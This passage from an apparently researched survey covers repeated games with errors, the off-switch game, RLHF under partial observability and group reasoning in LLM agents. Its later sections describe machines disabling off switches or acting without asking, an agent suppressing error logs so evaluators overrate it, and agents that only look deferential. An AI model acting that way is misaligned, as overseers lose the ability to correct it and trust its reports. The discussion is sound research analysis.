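$$\tfrac12\left[1+(1-2\varepsilon)^n\right],$$

which tends to one half. The remaining moves form a second chain that never touches the first, so the two moves in any one round are independent. The players therefore spend a quarter of their time in each of the four outcomes and average (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25, as they would by tossing coins.

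A lower error rate only delays the decline. At a 10% error rate, a player's chance of cooperating falls to 55% by round 10, while at 1% it takes about 100 rounds to fall to 57%. Perception errors have the same effect, because a player who misreads a move copies it wrongly.

Harsher strategies do even worse. Players who use grim trigger defect forever after any defection, so at a 1% error rate their cooperation lasts about 50 rounds on average. *Cooperation, Retaliation and Forgiveness in Revision Games* (2021) simulated a related game, in which players can revise their moves until a deadline. At error rates of 2%, 10% and 30%, the mildest of three levels of retaliation earned the most.

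### Forgiving, making amends and changing course

The simplest repair is to defect only after two defections in a row. But an opponent who alternates between defecting and cooperating then goes unpunished and averages 4, leaving the tolerant player with 1.5. Generous tit-for-tat avoids this, as *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016) explains, by making forgiveness random. After a defection, a generous player cooperates with some probability $g$. To find how large $g$ can safely be, consider an opponent who defects once and then goes back to cooperating:

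- The defection earns the opponent 5 instead of 3, a gain of 2.
- In the next round, the generous player retaliates with probability $1-g$, and the opponent then gets 0 instead of 3.
- The defection does not pay as long as $2\le 3(1-g)$, which gives $g\le\tfrac13$.

An opponent who defects in every round averages $5g+(1-g)=1+4g$, which exceeds 3 only if $g$ is above one half. The limit is therefore 1/3. If one of two players with $g=1/3$ defects by mistake, each defection provokes another with probability 2/3, so the mistake causes two further defections on average before cooperation resumes.

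The 1/3 figure assumes patient players and rare errors. At a 10% error rate, occasional defections start to benefit the defector once $g$ exceeds about 23%, because accidents weaken the link between a defection and its punishment. A designer therefore needs to know both the payoffs and the error rate to choose $g$ well.

Contrite tit-for-tat uses a record of each player's standing. Both players start in good standing. A player loses it by defecting without justification and regains it by cooperating. Defection is justified only when the defector is in good standing and the other player is not. A contrite player defects when this condition holds and otherwise cooperates. If player 1 defects by accident, player 2 defects once while player 1 cooperates, and then both cooperate again. A player who deliberately defects in every round gains an advantage only in the first round.

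Contrition works only if both players see what was actually done. Suppose player 1 cooperates but player 2 misreads the move as a defection. Player 2 defects and considers this justified. Player 1, who knows of no offence, considers it unjustified and defects in the next round, which player 2 sees as a new offence. If all errors are perception errors, each player always believes its own defections are justified, so neither makes amends. Contrite tit-for-tat then produces the same moves as ordinary tit-for-tat, and the average payoff falls to 2.25. The same happens if an agent's action misfires and the agent does not notice.

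A player using win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move after earning 5 or 3 and switches after earning 1 or 0. If player 1 defects by mistake, it earns 5 and defects again, while player 2 earns 0 and switches to defection. Both then earn 1 and switch back to cooperation. A misread move leads to the same sequence one round later. The strategy restores cooperation after both kinds of error without any record of standing, but each error lowers payoffs more because both players defect for a round.

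The table gives the long-run averages when both players use the same strategy, with $g=\tfrac13$ for generous tit-for-tat:

| Strategy | 1% execution errors | 1% perception errors | 10% execution errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 2.97 | 2.98 | 2.74 |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | 2.98 | 2.25 | 2.81 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 2.95 | 2.95 | 2.60 |
| Always cooperate | 2.99 | 3.00 | 2.89 |

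Players who always cooperate do best with each other, but anyone can exploit them. Win-stay, lose-shift has a milder form of this weakness. Against a permanent defector, it returns to cooperation every second round, which gives the defector an average of about 3 per round. With these payoffs and a 1% error rate, that is slightly more than the 2.95 that two win-stay, lose-shift players each earn when paired. If the win-stay, lose-shift player returns to cooperation only nine times in ten after mutual defection, the defector's average falls to about 2.9.

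The repairs also depend on both players using the same one. If a tit-for-tat player meets a win-stay, lose-shift player, one slip starts a three-round cycle in which each player defects alone once and both defect together once. Each player then averages 2 points per round, less than when both play tit-for-tat.

In larger groups, players may decide whom to help based on reputation rather than their own past interactions. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (2025) found that this kind of cooperation needs a higher benefit-to-cost ratio to survive as execution or perception errors become more common.

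### Trembling hands

Reinhard Selten (1975) included the possibility of mistakes in his definition of a good strategy. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which nobody can gain by changing only their own. Some Nash equilibria hold only if nobody ever makes a mistake. Suppose two players each choose X or Y, and both earn 1 if both choose X and 0 otherwise. "Both choose Y" is a Nash equilibrium, because a player who switches alone still earns 0. But if each player might pick X by accident, however rarely, choosing X becomes strictly better.

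Selten's trembling-hand perfection rules out such cases. A strategy profile $\sigma$ (one strategy per player) is trembling-hand perfect if some sequence of profiles $\sigma^1,\sigma^2,\dots$ converges to $\sigma$, every profile in the sequence gives every action positive probability, and each player's strategy in $\sigma$ is a best response to the other players' strategies in every $\sigma^k$.

Selten defined this for finite games. In a game with no fixed end, the related test is whether a strategy remains a best response after every possible history, including one that begins with an accident. Tit-for-tat fails this test. Let $\delta$ be the value to a player of one point in the next round relative to one point now. A single defection against tit-for-tat gains 2 now and loses 3 in the next round, so the threat of retaliation deters it only if $\delta\ge\tfrac23$. If the other player has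 just defected by accident, retaliating brings 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, worth $5/(1-\delta^2)$, while forgiving restores cooperation at once, worth $3/(1-\delta)$. Retaliating is at least as good only if $5\ge3(1+\delta)$, or $\delta\le\tfrac23$. Except at $\delta=\tfrac23$, any player patient enough to be deterred by the threat would therefore do better to forgive than to retaliate.

Contrite tit-for-tat passes the test if $\delta\ge\tfrac23$. The player who punishes earns 5, and the player who slipped prefers to accept a payoff of 0 for one round because that restores cooperation.

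Trembling-hand perfection is of little use for predicting how a strategy performs when errors are common, because it is defined in the limit as errors become vanishingly rare. Selten also assumes that errors are independent, whereas agents built on the same model might all defect by mistake at once.

### When players see only a signal

Economists study perception errors as "imperfect monitoring." In the model of Green and Porter (1984), firms tacitly agree to restrict their output to keep the price high. They can't see each other's output, only the market price, which falls when a firm cheats but also when demand is weak. The firms keep to the agreement until the price drops below a trigger level, then compete for a fixed number of periods before returning to it. Under this plan no firm cheats, but weak demand still sets off price wars. The firms have to go through with these price wars even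 though they know nobody cheated, because otherwise cheating would go unpunished.

The Prisoner's Dilemma shows how much players can lose this way. Suppose they cannot see each other's moves or infer them from their earnings, but both hear an alarm after some rounds. The alarm sounds 10% of the time when both cooperate and 60% of the time when one defects. A defector gains 2 points but raises the chance of an alarm by 50 percentage points, so each player must lose at least 4 points after an alarm to deter defection. If the players are very patient, three rounds of mutual defection after each alarm are enough, but two are not. With three, the players average about 2.54 points per round. No plan that punishes both players alike can average more than 2.6, because false alarms follow 10% of the rounds in which both cooperate, and each player loses at least 4 points after each one.

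Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1990) turned this reasoning into a general method. They split player $i$'s average payoff into what the player earns now and what the plan promises after each public signal $y$:

$$v_i=(1-\delta)\,u_i(a)+\delta\sum_y \rho(y\mid a)\,w_i(y).$$

Here $a$ is the pair of moves, $u_i(a)$ is player $i$'s payoff this round, $\rho(y\mid a)$ is the probability of signal $y$ given those moves, and $w_i(y)$ is the future payoff promised to player $i$ after that signal. The promised payoffs must deter defection, and the players must be able to sustain them too. The method starts with all conceivable payoffs, discards those that no promises within the set can support, and repeats this with the payoffs that are left. The final set contains the payoffs that players can sustain by responding to public signals.

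Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994) proved that patient players can come close to full cooperation if the signals give enough statistical evidence of who defected. The players' strategies can then shift payoff from the offender to the victim instead of punishing both. Contrite tit-for-tat does the same when a player who defected by mistake accepts a payoff of 0 while the other earns 5.

These results hold only if everyone sees the same signal, which makes the start and end of a punishment common knowledge. Under private monitoring, each player sees its own noisy signal and doesn't know what the others saw. Suppose the plan is to cooperate and to punish after a bad signal. A player who trusts the plan believes the other player cooperated, so it attributes a bad signal to noise. Punishing would only provoke retaliation, but if nobody punishes, players gain by defecting.

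Ely and Välimäki (2002) found a way round this for the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player randomises so that the other does equally well by cooperating or defecting, whatever has happened so far, so neither needs to guess what the other saw. If signals are accurate enough, patient players can come close to full cooperation. But the probabilities have to be exactly right, and an indifferent player has no positive reason to follow the plan. Kandori and Matsushima (1998) instead let players announce what they saw, which adds the assumption that the announcements arrive. The announcements make the information public again, and Kandori and Matsushima design the punishments so that nobody gains by lying.

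LLM agents that set prices can face a similar problem. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), each agent observes its own price, sales and profit but does not know how demand works. The threat of a price war seems to influence such agents. In an experiment in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), agents charged significantly more after researchers wrote a concern about price wars into the agents' notes.

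### LLM agents in noisy repeated games

The evidence on how LLM agents cope with noise in repeated games is thin, and much of it is indirect. In the experiments of Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not choose each move. They wrote complete strategies in words, with instructions to be aggressive, cooperative or neutral, and GPT-4o turned these into programs that played matches of 1,000 rounds. In noisy matches, each move had a 10% chance of being reversed. Willis and colleagues do not say whether the prompts mentioned this, and for the noisy matches they give payoffs, not cooperation rates. When two cooperative strategies met, they averaged:

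| Model and prompt | No noise | 10% noise |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, direct prompt | 3.00 | 2.62 |
| GPT-4o, after criticising its own draft | 2.99 | 2.61 |
| GPT-4o, game presented as a real-world story | 2.82 | 2.74 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, direct prompt | 2.99 | 2.07 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, after criticising its own draft | 2.86 | 2.05 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, game presented as a real-world story | 2.64 | 2.51 |

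At the same noise level, two tit-for-tat players would average 2.25 and two unconditional cooperators 2.89. GPT-4o's strategies did about as well as win-stay, lose-shift. Two of Claude's three sets did worse than tit-for-tat, although they had cooperated almost perfectly without noise. Claude's strategies often compared the two players' running totals, which may have made them less forgiving of accidents. The story prompt removed most of the loss, so the problem was probably not a fixed limit of the model.

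Willis and colleagues also let populations of 12 players evolve, with successful players replacing others until only one attitude remained. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) repeated this with GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, using the same three prompts and 10% noise. When populations started with equal numbers of each attitude, noise increased the share of runs that ended with only aggressive players for all 12 combinations of model and prompt, from 13% to 29% on average. Under the direct prompt, the share rose from 2% to 24% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 2% to 14% for GPT-5.4 Mini.

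Chance alone would produce 33%, so noise removed most of the disadvantage of aggressive strategies without giving them much of an advantage. Willis and colleagues suggest that noise protects mild aggression because opponents cannot tell it from an accident. Zúñiga Bolívar ran each evolution 500 times but used only one set of 75 strategies per combination, so another set might give different shares.

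*Be Careful Who You Trust* (Liu, Dalton and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, in a repeated Stag Hunt of up to four rounds. Hare always yields 2, while Stag yields 4 if enough players choose it and 0 otherwise. Agents chose every move themselves, but the simulator reversed every move of certain agents, both in the shared transcript and in the result. Agents were prompted to consider whether they trusted the others, but were not told that anyone's moves were being reversed.

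In groups of five that needed three Stags, the agents' original choices would have succeeded in 97% of rounds with one reversed agent and in 78% with four. The actual success rate fell from 97% to 12%. The reversals themselves explain most of this drop, since even if all five agents choose Stag, four reversals leave only one. The agents whose moves were not reversed still adapted too little. With four reversed agents, they earned an average payoff of 1.44, although choosing Hare would have guaranteed them 2. A reversed agent could not detect its own fault because it saw only the altered transcript. The fault was permanent and limited to particular agents, so the results provide little evidence about occasional random errors.

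Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata (2026), in *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays*, delayed agents' observations instead of making them wrong. Pairs of GPT-5-mini or Claude Sonnet 4 agents played a continuous Prisoner's Dilemma for 60 seconds, with ten trials at each delay. Mutual cooperation fell substantially at delays of 5 and 10 seconds and partly recovered at 15 and 20, though the paper shows the rates only in charts. The prompt told the agents about the delay, but in one trial with a 5-second delay, an agent still mistook the other's late reaction for patience and defected again. All the agents in this test were assigned the same agreeable but anxious and careless personality, so other agents might react differently.

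A forgiving agent must tolerate some defections, and models differ widely in this. *Nicer than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2025) found that Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 rarely retaliated while an opponent defected less than 30% of the time. According to *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), earlier work found GPT-4 unforgiving after a single defection. In *CoopEval* (2026), models defected 80% to 100% of the time against players who had defected in the previous round, compared with 67% for generous tit-for-tat at its limit. This comparison is loose because the *CoopEval* figure appears to come from a test of reputation.

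Contrition requires the player who slipped to cooperate next, but a player that apologises may not do so. Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026), in *From Apology to Action*, told pairs of agents how a previous round had ended, let them apologise and offer compensation, and then had them choose a move. After one agent had defected alone, apologies with compensation from GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro led to mutual cooperation, but those from Claude Opus 4.8 and Mistral Large 3 did not. Mistral Large 3 also apologised after being exploited and then kept defecting even when its opponent cooperated. An agent that restores another's good standing because it apologised would therefore sometimes be wrong.

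LLM agents may also introduce noise themselves. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) measured how often models departed from the textbook strategy that best fitted their play. Depending on the model, this happened in 7% to 21% of rounds, with Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Nano near the top of that range. Some of these departures may have been deliberate, so the figures are better treated as upper limits on execution error.

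The surrounding software can cause execution errors too. The Prisoner's Dilemma simulation in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) records a defection if it cannot interpret an agent's reply after one retry, so a tit-for-tat opponent would retaliate against a formatting mistake. If the software reported the failed reply to both agents, they would have the shared record that contrite tit-for-tat needs.

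## The off-switch game when human and machine see different things

Players in a repeated game can retaliate against a bad move, but a person supervising a machine may have only an off switch, which is useless if the machine disables it. Most goals give a machine some reason to do that. In Stuart Russell's example, a robot told to fetch coffee can't do so if someone switches it off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) showed that a machine also has a reason to leave the switch alone if it wants what the human wants but is unsure what that is.

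### Why deferring can be the best choice

The machine is considering one action, whose value to the human is $u$. It can act at once, bypassing the human, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also defer by announcing the action and waiting for the human to allow it or press the off switch. Both sides receive the same payoff, but only the human knows $u$.

A rational human allows the action when $u$ is positive and blocks it when $u$ is negative, so deferring yields whichever is larger, $u$ or 0. Without asking, the machine has to choose on the basis of the average. Since $\max(u,0)$ is never below $u$ and never below 0,

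$$\mathbb{E}[\max(u,0)]\ \ge\ \max(\mathbb{E}[u],0).$$

Deferring is therefore never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if $u$ could be either positive or negative. Suppose $u$ is +2 or −1 at even odds. Acting is worth 0.5 on average and switching off is worth 0. Deferring is worth 1 on average, because the human blocks the action when $u$ is −1.

Waiting helps only because the human's choice is linked to $u$, the value of the action. If the switch-off were random and independent of $u$, waiting would be a gamble between acting and being off, and on average it could do no better than the better of those two options.

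The benefit also shrinks as the machine becomes more confident. If it is 99% sure that $u$ is +2, deferring is worth 1.98 and acting 1.97. If interrupting the human lowered the payoff by more than 0.01, the machine would act alone.

### A human who makes mistakes

Now suppose the human presses the wrong button with probability $e$. A good action goes ahead with probability $1-e$ and a bad one with probability $e$, so at even odds deferring is worth

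$$\tfrac12\cdot 2(1-e)-\tfrac12\cdot e = 1-1.5e.$$

Deferring beats acting only while $e$ is below one third. A more confident machine tolerates fewer mistakes. If it assigns probability $p$ to the good outcome, it defers only while $e$ is below $(1-p)/(1+p)$, which is about 5% when $p$ is 90% and 0.5% when $p$ is 99%. A machine that is certain of $u$ has no reason to defer to anyone who might err. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that this is sometimes right, since a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch.

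People probably err less when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this with a human who allows the action with a probability $\pi(u)$ that rises smoothly with $u$. If the machine's belief about $u$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, deferring beats the best alternative by

$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(u)]-|\mu|\Pr(C),$$

where $C$ is the event that the human overrules the machine's best guess. The first term multiplies the machine's uncertainty by how strongly the human's choice responds to $u$. The second is what the machine would expect to lose if the human overruled it at random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops the assumption of a normal distribution and covers any belief and any pattern of human error. The machine's choice then depends on five statistics.

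Designers might respond by making the machine less certain. In calculations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, extra uncertainty strengthened the machine's reason to defer but made it less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from. The machine was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence.

The machine decides using its own estimate of $e$, which may be wrong. If the human errs 5% of the time but the machine believes the rate is 40%, it acts alone at even odds and earns 0.5 instead of 0.925. *The Veto Variable* (2026) attributes to Carey the general objection that a machine with a wrong prior about the human's values or rationality can resist correction even though its designers followed the recipe. The paper also repeats Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' own caveat that the switch may not be the machine's only source of information. If the human errs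 10% of the time, deferring earns 0.85, but a machine that could disable the switch, find out $u$ for itself and then decide would earn 1.

### A rational human with a partial view

Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, go back to a perfectly rational human and change what each side can see. In one of their examples, a user asks an assistant to delete some files. The user's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only the user knows which. Another agent has written code that suits either the old version or the new one, and only the assistant knows which. The four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0:

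| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| User has version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| User has version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always asks. Users with version 1.0 would get −1 on average from running the code, so they refuse. Users with version 2.0 would get +2 on average, so they agree. The code then runs only on version 2.0, and the average payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

The assistant does better if it runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. This plan's average payoff is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75, higher than any other plan's. The user gives the same answers as before. The gain comes from running old code on version 1.0, which the user would have refused because they couldn't rule out a crash.

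The proof for the original game fails here because the user can no longer block an action exactly when it is harmful. If the assistant could tell the user which code it has, it could always defer and the average payoff would rise to 2.

Garber and colleagues prove that the machine can always defer to the human without loss if its observations add nothing to what the human's observations reveal about the state, as in the original game. If instead the human's observations add nothing to the machine's, the machine can always decide alone without loss. Neither result requires the better-informed side to know everything.

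Deference does not rise steadily between these extremes as the human learns more. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, an assistant whose user sees only the first digit should always defer. If the user sees the full number, the assistant does best by running one type of code without asking and asking about the other. The average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33, and the assistant defers half as often. Giving the machine less information can also reduce deference.

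Part of the explanation is that a request for permission carries information. If a user knows that the assistant asks only about new code, the user can infer from a request that the code is new. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026), which adds costs for asking and for overseeing, includes a case where the machine asks about everything. The human then learns nothing from the request, and either lets every proposal through or shuts down good ones along with bad ones.

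### How a message can reduce deference

When the human can't see what the machine sees, letting the machine send messages can raise the best achievable payoff and never lowers it. But if the number of possible messages is limited, messaging can make the machine defer less. The next table adapts an example by Garber and colleagues. The machine sees the column, the human sees the row, all twelve cells are equally likely, and being off is worth 0.

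| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | +10 | −20 | −2 |
| Row 2 | −20 | +10 | −2 |
| Row 3 | −20 | −20 | +3 |
| Row 4 | +20 | +20 | +20 |

Acting alone on X or Y would be a mistake, since each of those columns adds up to −10. What the machine should do on Z depends on how many messages it has:

- Without messages, a human who is always asked agrees only in row 4, so column Z yields 20. Acting alone on Z would yield the whole column, −2 − 2 + 3 + 20 = 19. The machine therefore always defers.
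- With two possible messages, the machine should use them to tell X from Y. The human can then also agree in row 1 for X and in row 2 for Y, which raises each column's yield from 20 to 30. But Z has no message of its own. If the machine sends the message for X, the human agrees in rows 1 and 4, and Z yields −2 + 20 = 18. Acting alone still yields 19, so the machine acts alone on Z.
- With three messages, the human knows the column and agrees on Z in rows 3 and 4, which yields 23. The machine always defers again.

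Going from no messages to two raises the total from 60 to 79 while deference falls from every case to two thirds of them. By making X and Y rarer and their stakes higher, Garber and colleagues can push the share of deferrals as close to zero as they like. (On this scale, their example has +2 where the table has +3. With +2, acting alone on Z and sharing the message for X both yield 18, so the machine could still always defer without loss. The +3 breaks the tie.)

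These plans maximise the payoff both sides share, so acting alone isn't obviously a fault. Garber and colleagues reply that the payoff may not capture everything the human cares about. In that case, the user who was never asked about the old code had no chance to object for a reason missing from the payoff table.

The human may also fail to infer anything from being asked. Garber and colleagues find that extra information can then lower the payoff. In one example, a human who can tell three situations apart gets an average payoff of 1/3, while one who can recognise only the worst of them gets 1/2. A machine helping such a person would have a reason to keep them less informed.

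The model has a single round, free feedback and a shared payoff. The examples disprove the claim that better information always increases deference, but Garber and colleagues do not estimate how often such cases arise in practice.

### Feedback on what the human can see

So far the machine has had the right goal, and only the decision to act has depended on the human's view. Developers of language models also use human judgements to shape the goal itself. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of outputs or behaviours, a program fits a score to their choices, and training pushes the model towards high scores. If people choose between two complete courses of events $s$ and $s'$ with probability

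$$P(s\succ s')=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(G(s)-G(s'))}},$$

where $G$ is the true value and $\beta$ measures how reliably they pick the better one, enough comparisons reveal $G$ up to a constant. This assumes that they see everything that happened.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse people who see only part of what happens and judge the rest by what they believe probably happened. Their main example is an agent that installs software and can suppress its error messages. Suppose, for illustration, that the installation works half the time, and that success is worth 4, a visible failure −2, a hidden failure −4 because nobody knows to fix it, and skipping the job 0. Logging errors honestly is then worth 1 on average, and hiding them is worth 0.

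An evaluator who sees an empty log assigns probability $h$ to the agent having hidden a failure and $1-h$ to it having skipped the job. The evaluator therefore values an empty log at $-4h$, and values hiding errors at an average of $\tfrac12\cdot4-\tfrac12\cdot4h=2-2h$, which is 1.5 when $h=\tfrac14$. Training favours hiding errors over honest logging whenever $h$ is below one half.

Lang and colleagues prove that this is one of two ways to go wrong. A policy's apparent value equals its true value, plus the average amount by which people overestimate it, minus the average amount by which they underestimate it. If training prefers a policy that is actually worse than the best one, that policy looks better but is worth less, so its apparent value minus its true value must be larger than the best policy's. Either people overestimate it more, which Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation,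 or they underestimate it less, which is called overjustification. An agent overjustifies when it gives up real value to look good, for example by filling the log with details the user doesn't want because a success might otherwise look like a skipped job. The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same observations.

One fix is to make the training method account for the evaluator's limited view. Lang and colleagues tried this with simulated evaluators in four versions of the installation task. Standard RLHF failed to find the best policy in all four, while the adapted method found it in three. They attributed one of those three successes to luck, because the feedback in that version did not contain enough information to identify the right goal.

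That information gap can remain even with unlimited feedback. In the installation example, a success produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the evaluator's choices reveal only an average value for the two kinds of success. A score can therefore fit all the feedback while giving an absurdly high value to success with suppressed errors.

The repair also assumes that the designer knows what the evaluator believes after seeing each log. Small mistakes about those beliefs cause only small mistakes in the inferred values, provided that the feedback would otherwise be enough to determine those values. But real evaluators differ from one another, and they don't form beliefs about every detail of a complex system. There is a proof that the problem exists, but four tiny simulated tasks are weak evidence that the repair would work for a large model.

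### What it costs to reach agreement

Another possible repair is for human and machine to talk until they agree on what an action is worth. Robert Aumann proved that rational agents with a common prior, meaning the same probabilities before they receive any private information, must agree once their estimates are common knowledge. Scott Aaronson later showed that two such agents can come close to agreement in a number of messages that doesn't depend on how many states the world can be in.

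Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, drops the common prior. In his model, $N$ agents discuss $M$ objectives, each of which depends on which of $D$ states holds. They have to bring their estimates to within $\varepsilon$ of each other, with a total probability of failure of at most $\delta$. He proves that rational agents with unlimited computing power can always do this within a number of messages of order

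$$MN^2D+\frac{M^3N^7}{\varepsilon^2\delta^2}.$$

The first term is the work the agents need to do to reach a common prior, and the second is the work needed to agree once they have one. The first grows quickly with the complexity of the task, since a task with just thirty yes-or-no facts has about a billion possible states.

He also proves that in some cases any method needs at least $MN^2\log(1/\varepsilon)$ bits, up to a constant factor. Going from two agents to ten multiplies this minimum by 25. The minimum doesn't contain $D$, so a cleverer method might still avoid the billion messages. Nayebi closes most of this gap only for agents that first build a common prior in a particular way and change their beliefs by a limited amount with each bit. For them, the minimum grows with $D$, in proportion to how far apart their priors were.

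If agents report only whether their estimate is high, medium or low, instead of its exact value, the order of the upper bound stays the same. Noisy messages are a bigger problem. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) shows that agents with limited computing power and noisy messages can still agree with high probability, but the time the method takes grows exponentially with the number of states, agents and objectives.

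Nayebi concludes that encoding all human values is intractable and that people should settle on a short list of objectives. This conclusion depends on the full list being enormous, because the general minimum grows only in proportion to $M$. The bounds also cover a harder task than the off-switch game requires. To use the switch well, a human only needs to know whether $u$ is above or below zero, and the machine doesn't need to share the human's estimate. Even when agents agree on an estimate, it can be wrong.

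### Requiring deference directly

In all the versions of the off-switch game above, any deference comes from the machine's goal of serving the human. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) argues that building a machine with that goal is an unsolved problem. It instead offers a way to modify any goal so that a machine pursuing the modified goal accepts shutdown and neither prevents nor causes the button press.

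*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), also by Nayebi, builds deference into the machine's reward and claims a guarantee in an adapted version of Garber and colleagues' game. As *The Oversight Game* (2025) explains, his approach ranks values lexicographically and does not need the machine to be unsure of what people want. A lexicographic ranking compares options by the most important value first and uses the next only to break ties.

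Under such a rule, the assistant in the file-deletion example would put a working off switch above everything else and always ask, and the average payoff would fall from 1.75 to 1. The user would keep control but would still not know which code they were approving. If the assistant also had to report the type of code, the payoff would be 2, so a rule of deference works much better when the machine can also tell the human everything they need to know. A designer can't always make this possible, because the machine may see far more than a person has time to read.

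It is also unclear what to require. Soares and colleagues (2015) wanted machines that tolerate or assist attempts to correct them and that repair broken safety measures. Thornley asks only that a machine shut down when someone presses the button and not try to prevent or cause the pressing. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the ban on causing shutdown requests, since a machine about to cause a catastrophe perhaps ought to encourage people to shut it down. It also limits the requirements to specified circumstances, so a machine with a partial or false view of its situation could wrongly conclude that they don't apply.

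*The Veto Variable* describes a different route, suggested by Paul Christiano. Training that rewards deference and penalises avoiding shutdown may plausibly make deference a stable trait. But if people give those rewards, they can reward only the deference they observe. Lang and colleagues' result then applies again, because a machine that only looked deferential in the logs would score as well as one that was deferential.

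## Groups in which each agent holds part of the evidence

In the file-deletion example, the average payoff rose to 2 once the assistant could tell the user which code it had, assuming that it did so. Agents that share a goal and have a reliable channel can still choose badly because nobody mentions the fact that would change the decision.

### The hidden profile task

The psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced a test for this problem in 1985. A group must choose between several options. All members share some facts, and each member also knows something the others don't. The shared facts favour a wrong option, but all the facts together favour the right one. Nobody tells the members that their information differs. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, because no member alone can see the full case for the right option.

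Suppose four agents have to choose between two suppliers, Alpha and Beta, and every fact in the table counts equally:

| Fact | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha is cheaper | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Alpha delivers faster | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Alpha offers a longer warranty | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Beta answers support calls at night | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Beta's parts fail less often | ✓ | | | |
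| Beta passed a security audit | | ✓ | | |
| Beta has spare capacity | | | ✓ | |
| Beta's product fits the existing software | | | | ✓ |

Each agent counts three points for Alpha and two for Beta, so all four would vote for Alpha, but the full table favours Beta five to three. If one agent reveals its private fact, the other three see a tie and that agent still prefers Alpha. All four prefer Beta only after three of them have revealed their private facts.

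In ordinary conversation, a fact that only one agent knows is less likely to come up than a fact they all know. Suppose each of four agents has a 30% chance of mentioning any given fact it knows. A fact they all know comes up with probability 1 − 0.7⁴ = 76%, while a private fact comes up only 30% of the time. If there are four private facts, at least three of them come up in just 8% of discussions. People show the same bias. Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, cite a 2012 meta-analysis which found that groups talked much more about common information than about unique information, and were significantly less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had every fact.

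In the coin game, each agent knew that the other had a coin and what each result would mean, but members of a hidden profile group don't know that there is anything to ask about. A team that talks until it agrees therefore implicitly assumes that important facts will come up without a procedure for finding them.

### How groups of language models perform

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) presents HiddenBench, a benchmark of 65 tasks in which each agent holds part of the evidence. Li and colleagues wrote three of the tasks, adapted five from studies of human groups, and selected 57 from 200 that GPT-4.1 generated. They kept a generated task only if GPT-4.1 agents got it right at least 80% of the time when given all the facts, and at most 20% of the time when the facts were split among them and they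 couldn't discuss them.

One of the hand-written tasks asks four village leaders where to evacuate. One leader knows that the river's water level is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth knows that a fire is blocking the truck. The first two facts together rule out the bridge, and the other two rule out the tunnel. This task is harder than choosing a supplier, because a leader who knows only about the truck has little reason to think it matters.

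The study tested fifteen models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta, with ten sessions per task. On average, single agents with all the facts were right 80.7% of the time, while agents that each held part of the facts were right 30.1% of the time after discussion. The best model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, reached 67.1% after discussion, compared with about 98% when a single agent had all the facts. Discussion did not improve GPT-5-nano's accuracy.

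Li and colleagues also gave the three hand-written tasks to 24 groups of four people. Discussion raised their accuracy from 12.5% to 38.5%, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the facts. It raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 0.8% to 23.3%, compared with 73.3% with all the facts. So the people were worse than GPT-4.1 at solving the tasks but better at pooling what they knew.

To find the cause, Li and colleagues repeated 18 tasks in two modified versions. In one, every agent shared all its information in the first round. In the other, an extra agent summarised the discussion after each round.

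| Version | GPT-4.1 | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| Summary after each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Full disclosure in the first round | 92.6% | 98.2% |

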